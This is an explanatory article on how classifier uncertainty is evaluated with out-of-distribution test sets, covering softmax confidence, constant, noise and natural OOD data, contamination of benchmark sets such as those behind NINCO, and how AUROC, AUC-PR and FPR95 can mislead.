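# Testing Classifier Uncertainty on Constant, Noise and Natural Out-of-Distribution Data

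## How a classifier's uncertainty is tested on unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is a branch of machine learning that aims to recognise inputs that differ in kind from a model's training data. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which assign every input to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier for cats and dogs will answer "cat" or "dog" even for a photograph of a bird, a plain grey square or television static. But it can attach a low confidence to the answer, so that a person or another program can step in. To check whether this happens, researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs, compute a score for each, and measure how well the scores separate the two groups.

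In-distribution (ID) data is the kind of data the classifier was trained on. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data is any other kind, which the classifier should flag. A score computed for each input ranks inputs from familiar to unfamiliar. The benchmarks repeatedly use four types of OOD data. In constant sets, every pixel or feature of an input has the same value. Noise sets consist of independent random values. Out-of-range sets are real data left unscaled, so the values lie far outside the training range. Natural sets are real data from other datasets or from classes left out of training. The first three types are called "non-natural".

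### Logits and softmax

A modern classifier is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters that training sets by means of labelled examples. For each input the network outputs one real number per class. These numbers are the logits, and they can be positive or negative and of any size. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to zₖ of a network with k classes into probabilities:

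pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

Softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so the results are positive and sum to one for any logits, including those produced from noise. For three classes with logits 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. Doubling the logits to 6, 2 and 0 raises the top probability to 98%. Adding ten to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

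Softmax confidence is the highest of the class probabilities. With ten classes it cannot fall below 10%, and it reaches that floor only when all ten logits are equal. Ideally a meaningless input would produce equal logits, but ordinary training doesn't teach the network to do this, since every training example belongs to one of the classes. In *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) give the example of a bird shown to the cat-and-dog network. The bird's features fit "cat" badly, but they may fit "dog" even worse, so most of the probability goes to "cat". Softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns a small difference between them into a large difference in probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier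 of handwritten digits, its average softmax confidence was 91%.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Low confidence can have two causes. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data itself. The standard example is a fair coin. Elflein (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, notes that nobody can predict the toss with better than 50% accuracy and that collecting more tosses does not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. The uncertainty about the bird is epistemic, so adding enough labelled birds to the training set removes it.

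According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty together, someone who knew the exact class probabilities for an input would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if several classes remained possible. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a coin toss becomes partly predictable once the coin's full physical state is known, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in the distinction itself, though the field still uses these terms.

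An OOD input is a standard example of epistemic uncertainty, which softmax probabilities express poorly. A classifier might give "cat" and "dog" equal probability both for a blurred photograph of a dog and for a picture of a bird, so the probabilities don't distinguish the two cases. Gawlikowski and colleagues therefore treat the softmax output as an estimate of data uncertainty only. Many methods in this field are designed to estimate epistemic uncertainty as well. Researchers usually evaluate them by OOD detection, which *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, describes as a common proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty.

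In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) tested how well OOD detection works as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. They ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about fifty human labels each. They used the labels to estimate, for each image, how much worse the classifier's prediction was than the best possible one, which is the quantity that several measures of epistemic uncertainty are meant to estimate. The ranking by this standard was almost unrelated to the ranking by OOD detection: the correlations were 0.18 and 0.04 for two groups of OOD sets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With other ways of measuring error, the correlations rose to between 0.22 and 0.53. Ranking first in OOD detection is therefore evidence that a method can separate certain datasets, which is useful, but not that it measures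 epistemic uncertainty in general.

### The benchmark step by step

Elflein's experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, make a convenient running example.

1. Train the classifier on ID data only, here the clothing pictures and their labels. Some methods also need examples of outliers during training. Elflein gave those methods uniform random noise, on the grounds that a real OOD dataset may not be available in practice.
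2. Compute one score for every test input. The ID test inputs are clothing pictures held back from training. The OOD inputs come from one other source at a time, such as handwritten digits, Japanese characters, constant images or noise.
3. Pool the two groups and rank all the inputs by score. A perfect score puts every clothing picture on the familiar side of every OOD input.
4. Summarise the ranking in one number. The two most common are AUROC, the probability that a random ID input ranks as more familiar than a random OOD input, and AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which also depends on the share of ID inputs in the pool. Elflein reports AUC-PR.
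5. Repeat for each OOD set, and retrain from several random starting points, or seeds. Elflein used five.

A deployed system would also need a threshold, a score beyond which it flags the input. The benchmark mostly doesn't need one, because AUROC and AUC-PR summarize performance across all thresholds. This makes methods easy to compare, but both metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so a good result doesn't show that the raw confidence values are sensible.

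The repeats in the last step are easy to skip and take a lot of computation. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues), a benchmark that tested more than thirty methods in the same way, ran each method once and listed this as a weakness. Its successor, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), used three training runs for everything except its largest dataset. Results varied a lot between runs for some methods and very little for others. With CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, as ID data and clearly different images as OOD data, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 90.73% and a standard deviation of 0.43%. OpenGAN, a method that learns from artificially generated outliers, had an average of 54.61% and a standard deviation of 15.51%, so a single run could have looked respectable or worse than guessing.

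### Where the protocol came from

Hendrycks and Gimpel's 2016 paper, published at ICLR in 2017, set the pattern for later tests. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits it with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with making the field much easier to enter by using one public dataset as the OOD set for another. Earlier work on anomalies had often relied on poor or proprietary data. Hendrycks and Gimpel scored each input by the softmax confidence of an ordinary classifier.

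The unfamiliar inputs for MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, were three natural datasets and two kinds of synthetic noise. For CIFAR-10 and its hundred-class version, CIFAR-100, they were photographs of scenes from the SUN dataset and Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve.

| Training data | OOD set | AUROC (%) | Mean softmax confidence on the OOD set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
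| MNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 96 | 86 |
| MNIST | notMNIST (printed characters) | 85 | 92 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 in black and white | 95 | 87 |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99 | 83 |
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91 | 56 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88 | 77 |

The MNIST classifier was 91% confident about Gaussian noise, but the score still separated noise from digits well, with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits mostly received even higher confidence. Average confidence on Gaussian noise was 77% for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but AUROC was 97% for CIFAR-10 and 88% for CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 is a harder task, on which the classifier made about four times as many errors. It was presumably less confident about its ID images too, which would make them harder to separate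 from noise.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also established the metrics. They reported AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, which they calculated twice because it depends on whether ID or OOD inputs are the positive class. They tested text as well as images. Softmax confidence separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 95%. For a grammar tagger trained on newspaper text, it separated that text from weblogs, which are much closer in style, with an AUROC of only 61%.

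They presented this as a baseline for others to beat, and improved on it in the same paper by adding a component to the digit classifier that learned to tell clean digits from blurred, rotated or noisy ones. AUROC rose to 100% on every MNIST pairing, though the training outliers included digits with Gaussian noise added, so the Gaussian test set was not entirely unfamiliar. Within a year, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a method called ODIN and reported that it beat the baseline consistently and by a large margin.

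Later tests on CIFAR-10 did not reproduce that margin. Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 82.87% for ODIN on OOD images similar to the training data, against 88.03% for plain softmax confidence. ODIN scored higher on some other pairings. Zhang and colleagues used separate validation data to choose settings, and they note that the ODIN paper, like several others of its time, used the test data. This may explain part of the difference.

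### Why one OOD set cannot stand in for another

These benchmarks compare three kinds of uncertainty score. Output scores use the softmax confidence or logits from a single prediction by one network. Disagreement scores compare several predictions for the same input, either from a deep ensemble (several networks trained from different random starts) or from Monte Carlo dropout (one network run repeatedly with random units switched off). Density scores estimate how probable the input, or the network's internal representation of it, is under the training distribution.

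No score in any family is best for every OOD set, and Paplhám and colleagues use the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to explain why. The ranking that best separates OOD from ID inputs orders them by the ratio p_ood(x) / p_id(x), which is how much more likely input x is under the OOD data than under the ID data. Even if the training data stays fixed, p_ood(x) changes with each new OOD set, so the best possible score changes too.

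Suppose, for example, that all the training images are of medium brightness and that the score is how dark an image is. On an OOD set of nearly black images, this score is perfect, with an AUROC of 100%. On a set of nearly white images, it ranks every pair wrongly, and AUROC is zero. Real scores can fail in the same way. Elflein tested an energy score, which is computed from the overall size of the logits, on a network trained with clothing pictures as ID data and uniform noise as outliers. Its AUC-PR was 100% on the constant set, 82.67% on the noise set and 30.69% on the out-of-range set. The last figure is about as low as AUC-PR can go when half the inputs are ID, because the score ranked essentially every unscaled image as more familiar than every clothing picture. For disagreement within an ensemble of five networks, the pattern was nearly the reverse, at 65.17%, 53.54% and 97.98%.

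Elflein explains that natural and non-natural sets test different properties. To reject a natural image, a score has to respond to content, such as the difference between a shoe and a handwritten letter. Noise lies far from all the training data, and rejecting it requires a score that keeps indicating greater unfamiliarity as inputs get further from that data. A score can have one of these properties without the other.

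Using one OOD dataset to choose settings makes the problem worse. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) examined detectors fitted on some images from an OOD dataset and tested on others from the same dataset. Most of the apparent gain came from learning what that dataset looks like, and this part of the gain did not appear when the researchers held out the whole dataset.

Paplhám and colleagues, however, found that fourteen methods ranked in nearly the same order on OOD sets close to the training data as on sets far from it, with a correlation of 0.92 on CIFAR-10H and 0.74 on a dataset of faces. So a method that does well on one natural set, relative to other methods, will often do well on another. But all of those sets consisted of real images. The comparison included no constant, noise or out-of-range inputs, on which Elflein's scores ranged from perfect to nearly the worst possible.

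## How the constant, noise, out-of-range and natural test sets are made

Constant, noise and out-of-range inputs take only a few lines of code to produce. Natural sets take more work, because someone has to check that their contents are unfamiliar to the classifier, and that check has often failed for large photo collections. Elflein's thesis uses all four types and gives exact recipes for them.

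### Constant, noise and out-of-range inputs

Elflein scales ordinary images so that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. The non-natural inputs come from these recipes:

- For a constant input, draw one number uniformly from the range −1 to 1 and copy it to every position.
- For a noise input, draw a separate number for every position. Half of the noise inputs use a standard normal distribution (Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the other half use a uniform distribution from −1 to 1.
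- For an out-of-range input, take a real image and skip the scaling, so that its values run from 0 to 255. Elflein uses KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, against Fashion-MNIST classifiers, and SVHN, photographs of house numbers, against CIFAR-10 classifiers.

If valid pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), about half of the constant images have values below 0. Only about a third of the draws from the normal distribution fall within the valid range. The constant and noise sets therefore also contain out-of-range values, though these are far below 255.

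The out-of-range test comes from Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), whose paper *Posterior Network* introduced a density-based uncertainty method. They argued that models should easily detect data this far from the training distribution, and found that many could not. One of their digit classifiers was trained with uniform noise as its examples of outliers, all within the valid range of pixel values. When they used its softmax confidence as the score, AUC-PR was 60.76% on ordinary KMNIST characters and 9.35% on unscaled ones. The unscaled images are the ordinary ones multiplied by 255, so the drop comes from scale alone.

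### Why constant inputs are a special case

A Fashion-MNIST picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Constant images all lie on one line in that space. If a trained network always gives the same output for the same input, its scores for these images form a curve, with one score for each grey value between −1 and 1. Neighbouring grey values usually get similar scores, so ten thousand constant images carry little more information than a few dozen spaced evenly along the line. Retraining the network can therefore move the scores of a large part of the set from below those of the clothing pictures to above them, or the reverse, all at once.

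An average over the line can also hide a failure at one point on it. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?* that some detectors rejected most single-colour images but accepted every black one. A covered or broken camera might produce a black image.

Results on constant inputs vary between training runs. Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, trained networks to estimate the density of CIFAR-10 images. One training method averaged 58.75% AUC-PR on constants, with a spread of 28.17 points between runs. The lack of variety among constant inputs can't fully explain this, because results on noise can vary just as much. For the energy score of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the spread was 8.80 points on constants and 21.02 on noise.

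Noise images probably have a similar problem, although they look far more varied. The average of 784 independent uniform draws from −1 to 1 has a standard deviation of only 0.02, so all the uniform noise images have almost the same overall brightness. They also all lie about 16 units from the all-zero image, while the normally distributed ones lie about 28 units away. Every noise image differs in its details, but a network that has learned to summarise shapes and regions may barely distinguish between them. It would then give them all similar scores, which would rise or fall together.

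In Elflein's thesis, the column headings in the results tables for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 appear to be in the wrong order. Elflein trained only one ensemble per dataset, and in the tables for tabular data its results have a spread only on noise, which is presumably redrawn for each test. In the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 tables, that spread appears under "Constant" and "Textures". The results are consistent if the columns are really in alphabetical order. On Fashion-MNIST, the energy score trained with noise outliers would then have an AUC-PR of 100% on both noise and constants, and the 82.67% listed under "Noise" would be its result on printed letters. Ensemble disagreement would get 49.35% on constants and 65.17% on noise. The out-of-range figures for Fashion-MNIST would not change.

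### Other ways to make noise

There is no standard noise set. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier did clearly better on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise, so a single score on a mixture like Elflein's can average quite different results.

Elflein also made smoothed noise for a separate experiment by drawing uniform noise, averaging it over square blocks of pixels, and enlarging the result to the original size. Larger blocks make smoother images. Averaging keeps the expected brightness the same, whereas taking the maximum of each block, as an earlier study had done, makes the images brighter as the blocks grow. Blocks of one pixel give ordinary noise and a single block covering the whole picture gives a constant image, so noise and constant inputs are two ends of one scale of smoothness, which is useful to know when a score detects only one of them.

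A third approach starts from real images. In *Scale-Dropout*, Ahmed, Danouchi and colleagues (2023) added uniform noise of increasing strength to the input of a photo classifier. The variance of its repeated predictions rose with the noise, as it should, although the network still predicted "truck" or "bird". This test shows how a score responds to gradual damage, but not how much noise makes an image OOD, since a slightly noisy photo of a truck still belongs to a known class. In the "full-spectrum" version of OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues count corrupted images of known classes as ID, so a detector scores lower if it rejects them.

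Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 small sets of synthetic images, including black, white and grey images and several kinds of noise. Each set has 400 images, with sizes and file formats copied from real ImageNet pictures. They call these sets unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on their code, and recommend a pass or fail for each one. A detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of the images in a set when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Separate results prevent a good average from hiding a complete failure on black images. Many detectors that did well on natural images failed several of the tests.

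### The natural pairings

For natural data, Elflein pairs each training set with other datasets of the same format. No comparable datasets exist for the two tabular tasks, so Elflein follows Charpentier and colleagues in leaving some classes out of training and using them as OOD data.

| Training data | Natural OOD data |
|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST (digits), KMNIST (Japanese characters), NotMNIST (printed letters) |
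| CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes) | CIFAR-100 (photographs in a hundred classes), SVHN (house numbers), LSUN (scenes), CelebA (faces), Textures (surface patterns) |
| Segment (18 features, 7 classes) | The class "sky" |
| Sensorless Drive (49 features, 11 classes) | Classes 10 and 11 |

The Segment classifier therefore learns six classes and the Sensorless Drive classifier nine. The left-out classes come from the same measurements as the training data, so a detector can't succeed just by picking up a difference in camera or file format, as it might with SVHN or CelebA.

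Charpentier and colleagues scaled each feature in their tabular data using the smallest and largest values in the training set, so an ordinary test input can fall slightly outside the range from 0 to 1. They suggest this as one reason why competing methods did worse on tabular data than on images, where the valid range of pixel values is fixed in advance.

### What natural and non-natural sets test

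Elflein and colleagues have direct evidence that natural and non-natural test sets measure separate abilities. Natural sets test whether a model responds to content, while non-natural sets test whether it responds to distance from the training data. Elflein and colleagues compared density models trained on images or features alone with models that also learned the class labels. Learning the labels improved AUC-PR on natural sets by an average of 29.61% (relative), but made it 11.74% worse on non-natural sets.

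The labels teach a network which features separate a shirt from a coat, and those features also help with a handwritten letter. But the classification loss only rewards the network for telling the classes apart, and it doesn't limit the density far from all of them. When Elflein and colleagues gave this loss more weight, the estimated density grew exponentially with distance from the data, so the farthest inputs appeared to be the most familiar.

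Results vary a lot around the averages. On CIFAR-10, labels made detection of natural OOD data worse for two of the three training methods. According to Elflein's thesis, these experiments also used validation images from some of the natural OOD sets to choose between models (CIFAR-100 and CelebA for CIFAR-10, and MNIST and KMNIST for Fashion-MNIST). They used no constant or noise images for this, which gives the natural sets some advantage.

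The out-of-range set doesn't fit clearly into either category, because its images have real content and a score could reject them for that content or for their distance from the data. In practice it mostly tests distance. Multiplying images by 255 moves them so far from the data that a score that behaves correctly at a distance can reject them without using their content.

### Near and far

Natural sets also differ in difficulty. OpenOOD v1.5 divides them into "near" and "far" OOD data. It contains no constant, noise or out-of-range sets, so even its far group consists of real images.

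For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues divided the test sets into near and far groups by content. The near group is CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (a collection of small photographs), because both show specific objects, as CIFAR-10 does. The far group is MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365 (a collection of scenes). They removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with the training classes.

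This doesn't work for ImageNet-1K, the standard large dataset of photographs, because its thousand classes range from dog breeds to kitchen tools and almost anything is close to one of them. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the OOD sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. The near group consists of NINCO, described below, and SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 other categories of the larger ImageNet-21K. The far group consists of iNaturalist (plants), Textures and OpenImage-O (varied web photographs).

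"Near" therefore means similar content in one benchmark and low scores in the other, so detectors can be expected to do worse on the near sets for ImageNet. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey of methods built on networks trained with images and captions, instead puts iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in the near group. A claim that a method is good at near-OOD detection is therefore hard to interpret without the names of the datasets.

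### Familiar objects in the OOD sets

A set can also be hard because many of its images aren't OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues call an image OOD for ImageNet-1K only if it contains no object from any of the thousand classes, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen OOD sets by eye and left unclear cases out of the count.

| OOD set for ImageNet-1K | Images with an ID object (%) | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 |
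|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | Not used for ImageNet |
| Species | 57.0 | Not used |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | Near |
| Textures | 25.6 | Far |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | Not used |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | Far |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5 | Far |

Some of the contamination is visible from the labels. Places has a category "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". The largest group in Species is fungi, and ImageNet-1K has mushrooms. Other cases are visible only in the images, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky or a zebra among the "striped" textures. Filtering by label is not enough, because earlier researchers had removed four overlapping categories from Textures, such as "honeycombed", and about 20% of the remaining images still contained an ID object. Yet the 2025 survey describes the usual ImageNet sets, including Places, as rigorously filtered to prevent overlap.

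SSB-hard's place in the near group looks doubtful. Detectors do badly on it, but they should accept roughly two in five of its images. NINCO is clean and still hard, so contamination doesn't fully explain why the near group is difficult.

Contamination penalises better detectors more, because they recognise more of the hidden objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of an image of a desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer, a strong type of image classifier, recognised the pole, which is an ImageNet class, with high confidence, and the benchmark counted this as an error. ResNet-50, an older and weaker network, recognised nothing and had low confidence, which the benchmark counted as correctly detecting an OOD image.

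The effect on AUROC is easy to calculate. If a share q of the set really contains ID objects, then

measured AUROC = (1 − q) × AUROC on the true OOD images + q × AUROC on the contaminated images

For Places, q is 0.595. A perfect detector scores 100% on the true OOD images. If it treats the contaminated images like ordinary ID images, it scores 50% on them, and its measured AUROC is about 70%. A weaker detector that scores only 90% on the true OOD images but misses most of the hidden objects, and so scores 80% on the contaminated images, has a higher measured AUROC of 84%.

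Real detectors show the same tendency. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared softmax confidence with the Mahalanobis distance, a density score that measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes. They used FPR95, the share of OOD images a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID images. Removing the contaminated images from Species improved FPR95 by 25.6% for softmax confidence and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the apparent errors on Species were images containing an ID object.

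### How NINCO was cleaned

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that only manual inspection could produce a clean and difficult set, because automatic filtering would require the kind of detector that the set is meant to test. Their replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes come from Species, and the rest from sources such as food photographs, nursing-home objects and newly collected web images.

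They first checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions and biological taxonomy, interpreting the ImageNet classes broadly. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet class "orangutan" might include them, even though one of its listed names refers only to the Bornean species. Then they looked at every image themselves, with a vision transformer's five best guesses on screen to help them remember the thousand classes. They removed any image with even a partly visible ID object, any ambiguous image, and any image in which the supposed OOD object was missing, such as a photograph showing only animal tracks.

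The resulting set is much cleaner than the older ones, but it isn't a random sample of unfamiliar things. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose the classes to be varied and difficult, and they point out that nobody can sample at random from everything a classifier might be given. They also released 2,715 clean images that they identified while inspecting the older sets.

### Audits in 2026

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) gives an idea of how much cleaning matters by reporting the lowest FPR95 that any of 21 detectors achieved on each set, using one strong image classifier. This ranged from 1.2% to 48.2% on the eleven older sets, and was 12.2% on the pooled clean images from those sets and 16.9% on NINCO. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that 32.1% of the images in the set with the 48.2% result were ID. Even a perfect detector would accept about 95% of those, giving an FPR95 of around 30%, so contamination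 could account for most of the apparent errors. Clean sets can still be hard, however, as the lowest FPR95 was 65.0% on the paper's new set, which is drawn from ImageNet-1K's own validation images.

*ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, raises a concern that removing ID objects from the test images does not address. Many classifiers train on a very large general collection before they learn the ID classes. That collection may include images like those in the OOD set, which would inflate the results.

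*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, July 2026) describes another fault, in test sets made from left-out classes. On a benchmark of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, worse than guessing. Memos, the class used as OOD data, had never been removed from the training set, so the detector correctly ranked them as familiar. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, AUROC rose to 91.1%.

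Balachandran turned this into a test that needs no retraining. A classifier trained with labels can easily separate a class the network has trained on from the others, but a detector fitted to ID data scores that class as familiar. The test therefore flags an OOD set when a simple classifier trained with labels separates it from the ID data with an AUROC of at least 95%, while the better of two ordinary detectors stays below 65%. In trials with known answers, it flagged 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean cases.

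Balachandran then ran it on 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD data, with networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and OOD sets that included SVHN, Textures and MNIST. It raised only one alarm, a false one, for a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. These two datasets are hard to tell apart because the broad classes of CIFAR-10 closely resemble the narrower ones of CIFAR-100. A second network with a different design passed on the same pair.

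This is good evidence that the usual small-image pairings don't have this particular leak, as one would expect when the OOD data comes from a separate dataset. It doesn't rule out other kinds of contamination. STL-10 passed, although it shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. By the definition of Bitterwolf and colleagues, most of STL-10 is ID data for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the leakage test can't detect this. Balachandran's audit also left out the large ImageNet sets, where the contamination is worst.

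## What AUROC and AUC-PR measure, and how AUC-PR can mislead

AUROC, AUC-PR and FPR95 all start from the same thing: a list of test inputs sorted from most to least familiar. Suppose a test has four ID inputs with scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and four OOD inputs with scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The sorted list is

ID, ID, ID, OOD, OOD, ID, OOD, OOD.

The score makes one kind of mistake here, which is to place the last ID input below two OOD inputs.

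**AUROC** is the share of all pairs of one ID and one OOD input in which the ID input has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Here the ID input scores higher in 14 of 16 pairs, so AUROC is 0.875. The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a completely reversed one gives 0.

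AUC-PR treats one group as the positive class, for example ID. At a given threshold, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are positive, and recall is the share of positive inputs that are accepted. From the top of the list down, the precisions at the four ID inputs are 1, 1, 1 and 4/6. AUC-PR is commonly computed as the mean of these values, called average precision, which is 0.917 here. With OOD as the positive class, the list is read from the bottom, and the precisions are 1, 1, 3/4 and 4/5, with a mean of 0.888. AUROC is the same whichever group is positive.

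**FPR95.** With only four ID inputs, the threshold has to accept all of them to accept at least 95%. It then also accepts two of the four OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 50%.

The choice of positive class also changes FPR95. If OOD is positive, the threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. In the example, this gives 25% instead of 50%. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found both conventions in the literature, and some papers that don't specify one. Two published FPR95 values may therefore measure different things.

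*The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) also showed that joining a few points on the precision-recall curve with straight lines overstates AUC-PR, because precision doesn't change linearly with recall. In an extreme example with one measured point, straight lines gave an area of 0.50 when the correct value was 0.031.

### Changing the mix without changing the classifier

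Replacing each of the four OOD inputs with ten identical copies gives 40 OOD inputs without changing the classifier or its scores.

| Metric | 4 ID and 4 OOD inputs | 4 ID and 40 OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| FPR95 | 50% | 50% |
| Average precision, ID positive | 0.917 | 0.792 |
| Average precision, OOD positive | 0.888 | 0.986 |

AUROC and FPR95 are computed from proportions within each group, so copying the OOD inputs doesn't change them. Precision combines counts from both groups. The last ID input now has twenty OOD inputs ranked above it instead of two, which lowers the precision at that point from 4/6 to 4/24.

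The chance level of AUC-PR also depends on the share of positives in the test set. If that share is p, any long stretch from the top of a random ranking contains about the same share. Precision is therefore about p at every threshold, and so AUC-PR is about p. The chance level is 50% only when there are as many positives as negatives.

### The lowest possible AUC-PR

Even the worst ranking has an AUC-PR above zero. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, worked out the exact minimum. Take ID as positive, and suppose that every OOD input ranks above every ID input. To accept a share r of the ID inputs, the threshold first has to let in all the OOD inputs. The precision is then

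p·r / (p·r + 1 − p)

This is still above zero, and no ranking can do worse at the same recall, because there are no more OOD inputs to accept. The area under this worst curve, from r = 0 to r = 1, is

lowest AUC-PR = 1 + ((1 − p)/p) · ln(1 − p)

With equal groups, this floor is 1 + ln(0.5), or 30.69%. It is about 0.5% if 1% of the inputs are positive, and 74.4% if 90% are. A detector that gets every comparison wrong can therefore have a decent-looking AUC-PR. Average precision on a short list has a slightly higher floor (36.5% for four inputs of each kind), but the difference is negligible with thousands of inputs.

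Boyd and colleagues proposed a normalised AUC-PR, which subtracts the lowest possible score and divides by the distance from that score to 100%. The worst ranking then gets 0% and the best 100%, whatever the proportion of positive inputs. The chance level still changes with that proportion, from 27.9% when the groups are equal to 16.8% when 31.6% of the inputs are positive. Boyd and colleagues therefore claim only that their version reduces the effect of the proportion.

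### Decoding published tables

Elflein's thesis counts ID as positive and repeatedly reports an AUC-PR of 30.69% for out-of-range inputs. The cases include the energy score on Fashion-MNIST, the energy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and two density models trained on a CIFAR-10 classifier's features. The reported spread between training runs is 0.0, which here means that every run put the ID and OOD inputs in completely the wrong order. Reversing the score would separate the two groups perfectly on that test set, so it would be a mistake to read 30.69% as a weak but useful signal.

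Charpentier and colleagues also count ID as positive, but their groups have different sizes. They hold back 20% of each dataset for testing, which is 12,000 images for CIFAR-10. They don't say how many SVHN house-number images they use as OOD data, but the standard SVHN test set has 26,032. With those counts the floor is 17.76%, which is also the lowest result in their CIFAR-10 table. A prior network, a classifier that predicts a distribution over class probabilities, got that result on out-of-range images.

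The same reasoning gives approximate chance levels for the other tests. The counts below assume that the tabular classes are equally large and that all inputs from left-out classes and all 70,000 KMNIST characters serve as OOD data. A KMNIST test set of only 10,000 characters could not have produced the published 8.94%.

| Test in Charpentier and colleagues | ID inputs | OOD inputs | Chance (%) | Floor (%) | Lowest published AUC-PR (%) |
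|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment, class "sky" left out | 396 | 330 | 54.5 | 34.3 | 35.49 |
| Sensorless Drive, two classes left out | 9,574 | 10,638 | 47.4 | 28.7 | 29.59 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 12,000 | 26,032 | 31.6 | 17.8 | 17.76 |
| MNIST against KMNIST | 14,000 | 70,000 | 16.7 | 8.8 | 8.94 |

All the published results lie at or above the calculated floors, which supports the assumed counts without proving them.

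Some AUC-PR scores are therefore better or worse than they look. An ensemble scored by softmax confidence had an AUC-PR of 54.76% on Segment, which is no better than guessing. A dropout network on CIFAR-10 had a lower AUC-PR, 51.39%, but this is well above its chance level of 31.6%. A prior network had 60.76% on ordinary KMNIST characters, where guessing would give about 17%. In Elflein's main Fashion-MNIST table, the groups appear to be equal in size, so four of the six results for ensemble disagreement, which lie between 48% and 54%, are close to chance.

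Chance levels can differ even within a single document. Elflein's thesis reports AUC-PR scores of 16.49% and 15.5% on SVHN in two side experiments. Both are below 30.69%, the lowest possible score when the two groups are the same size, so the groups can't have been equal. With the full test sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and 26,032 SVHN images, the lowest possible score would be 15.4% and the chance level would be 27.8%.

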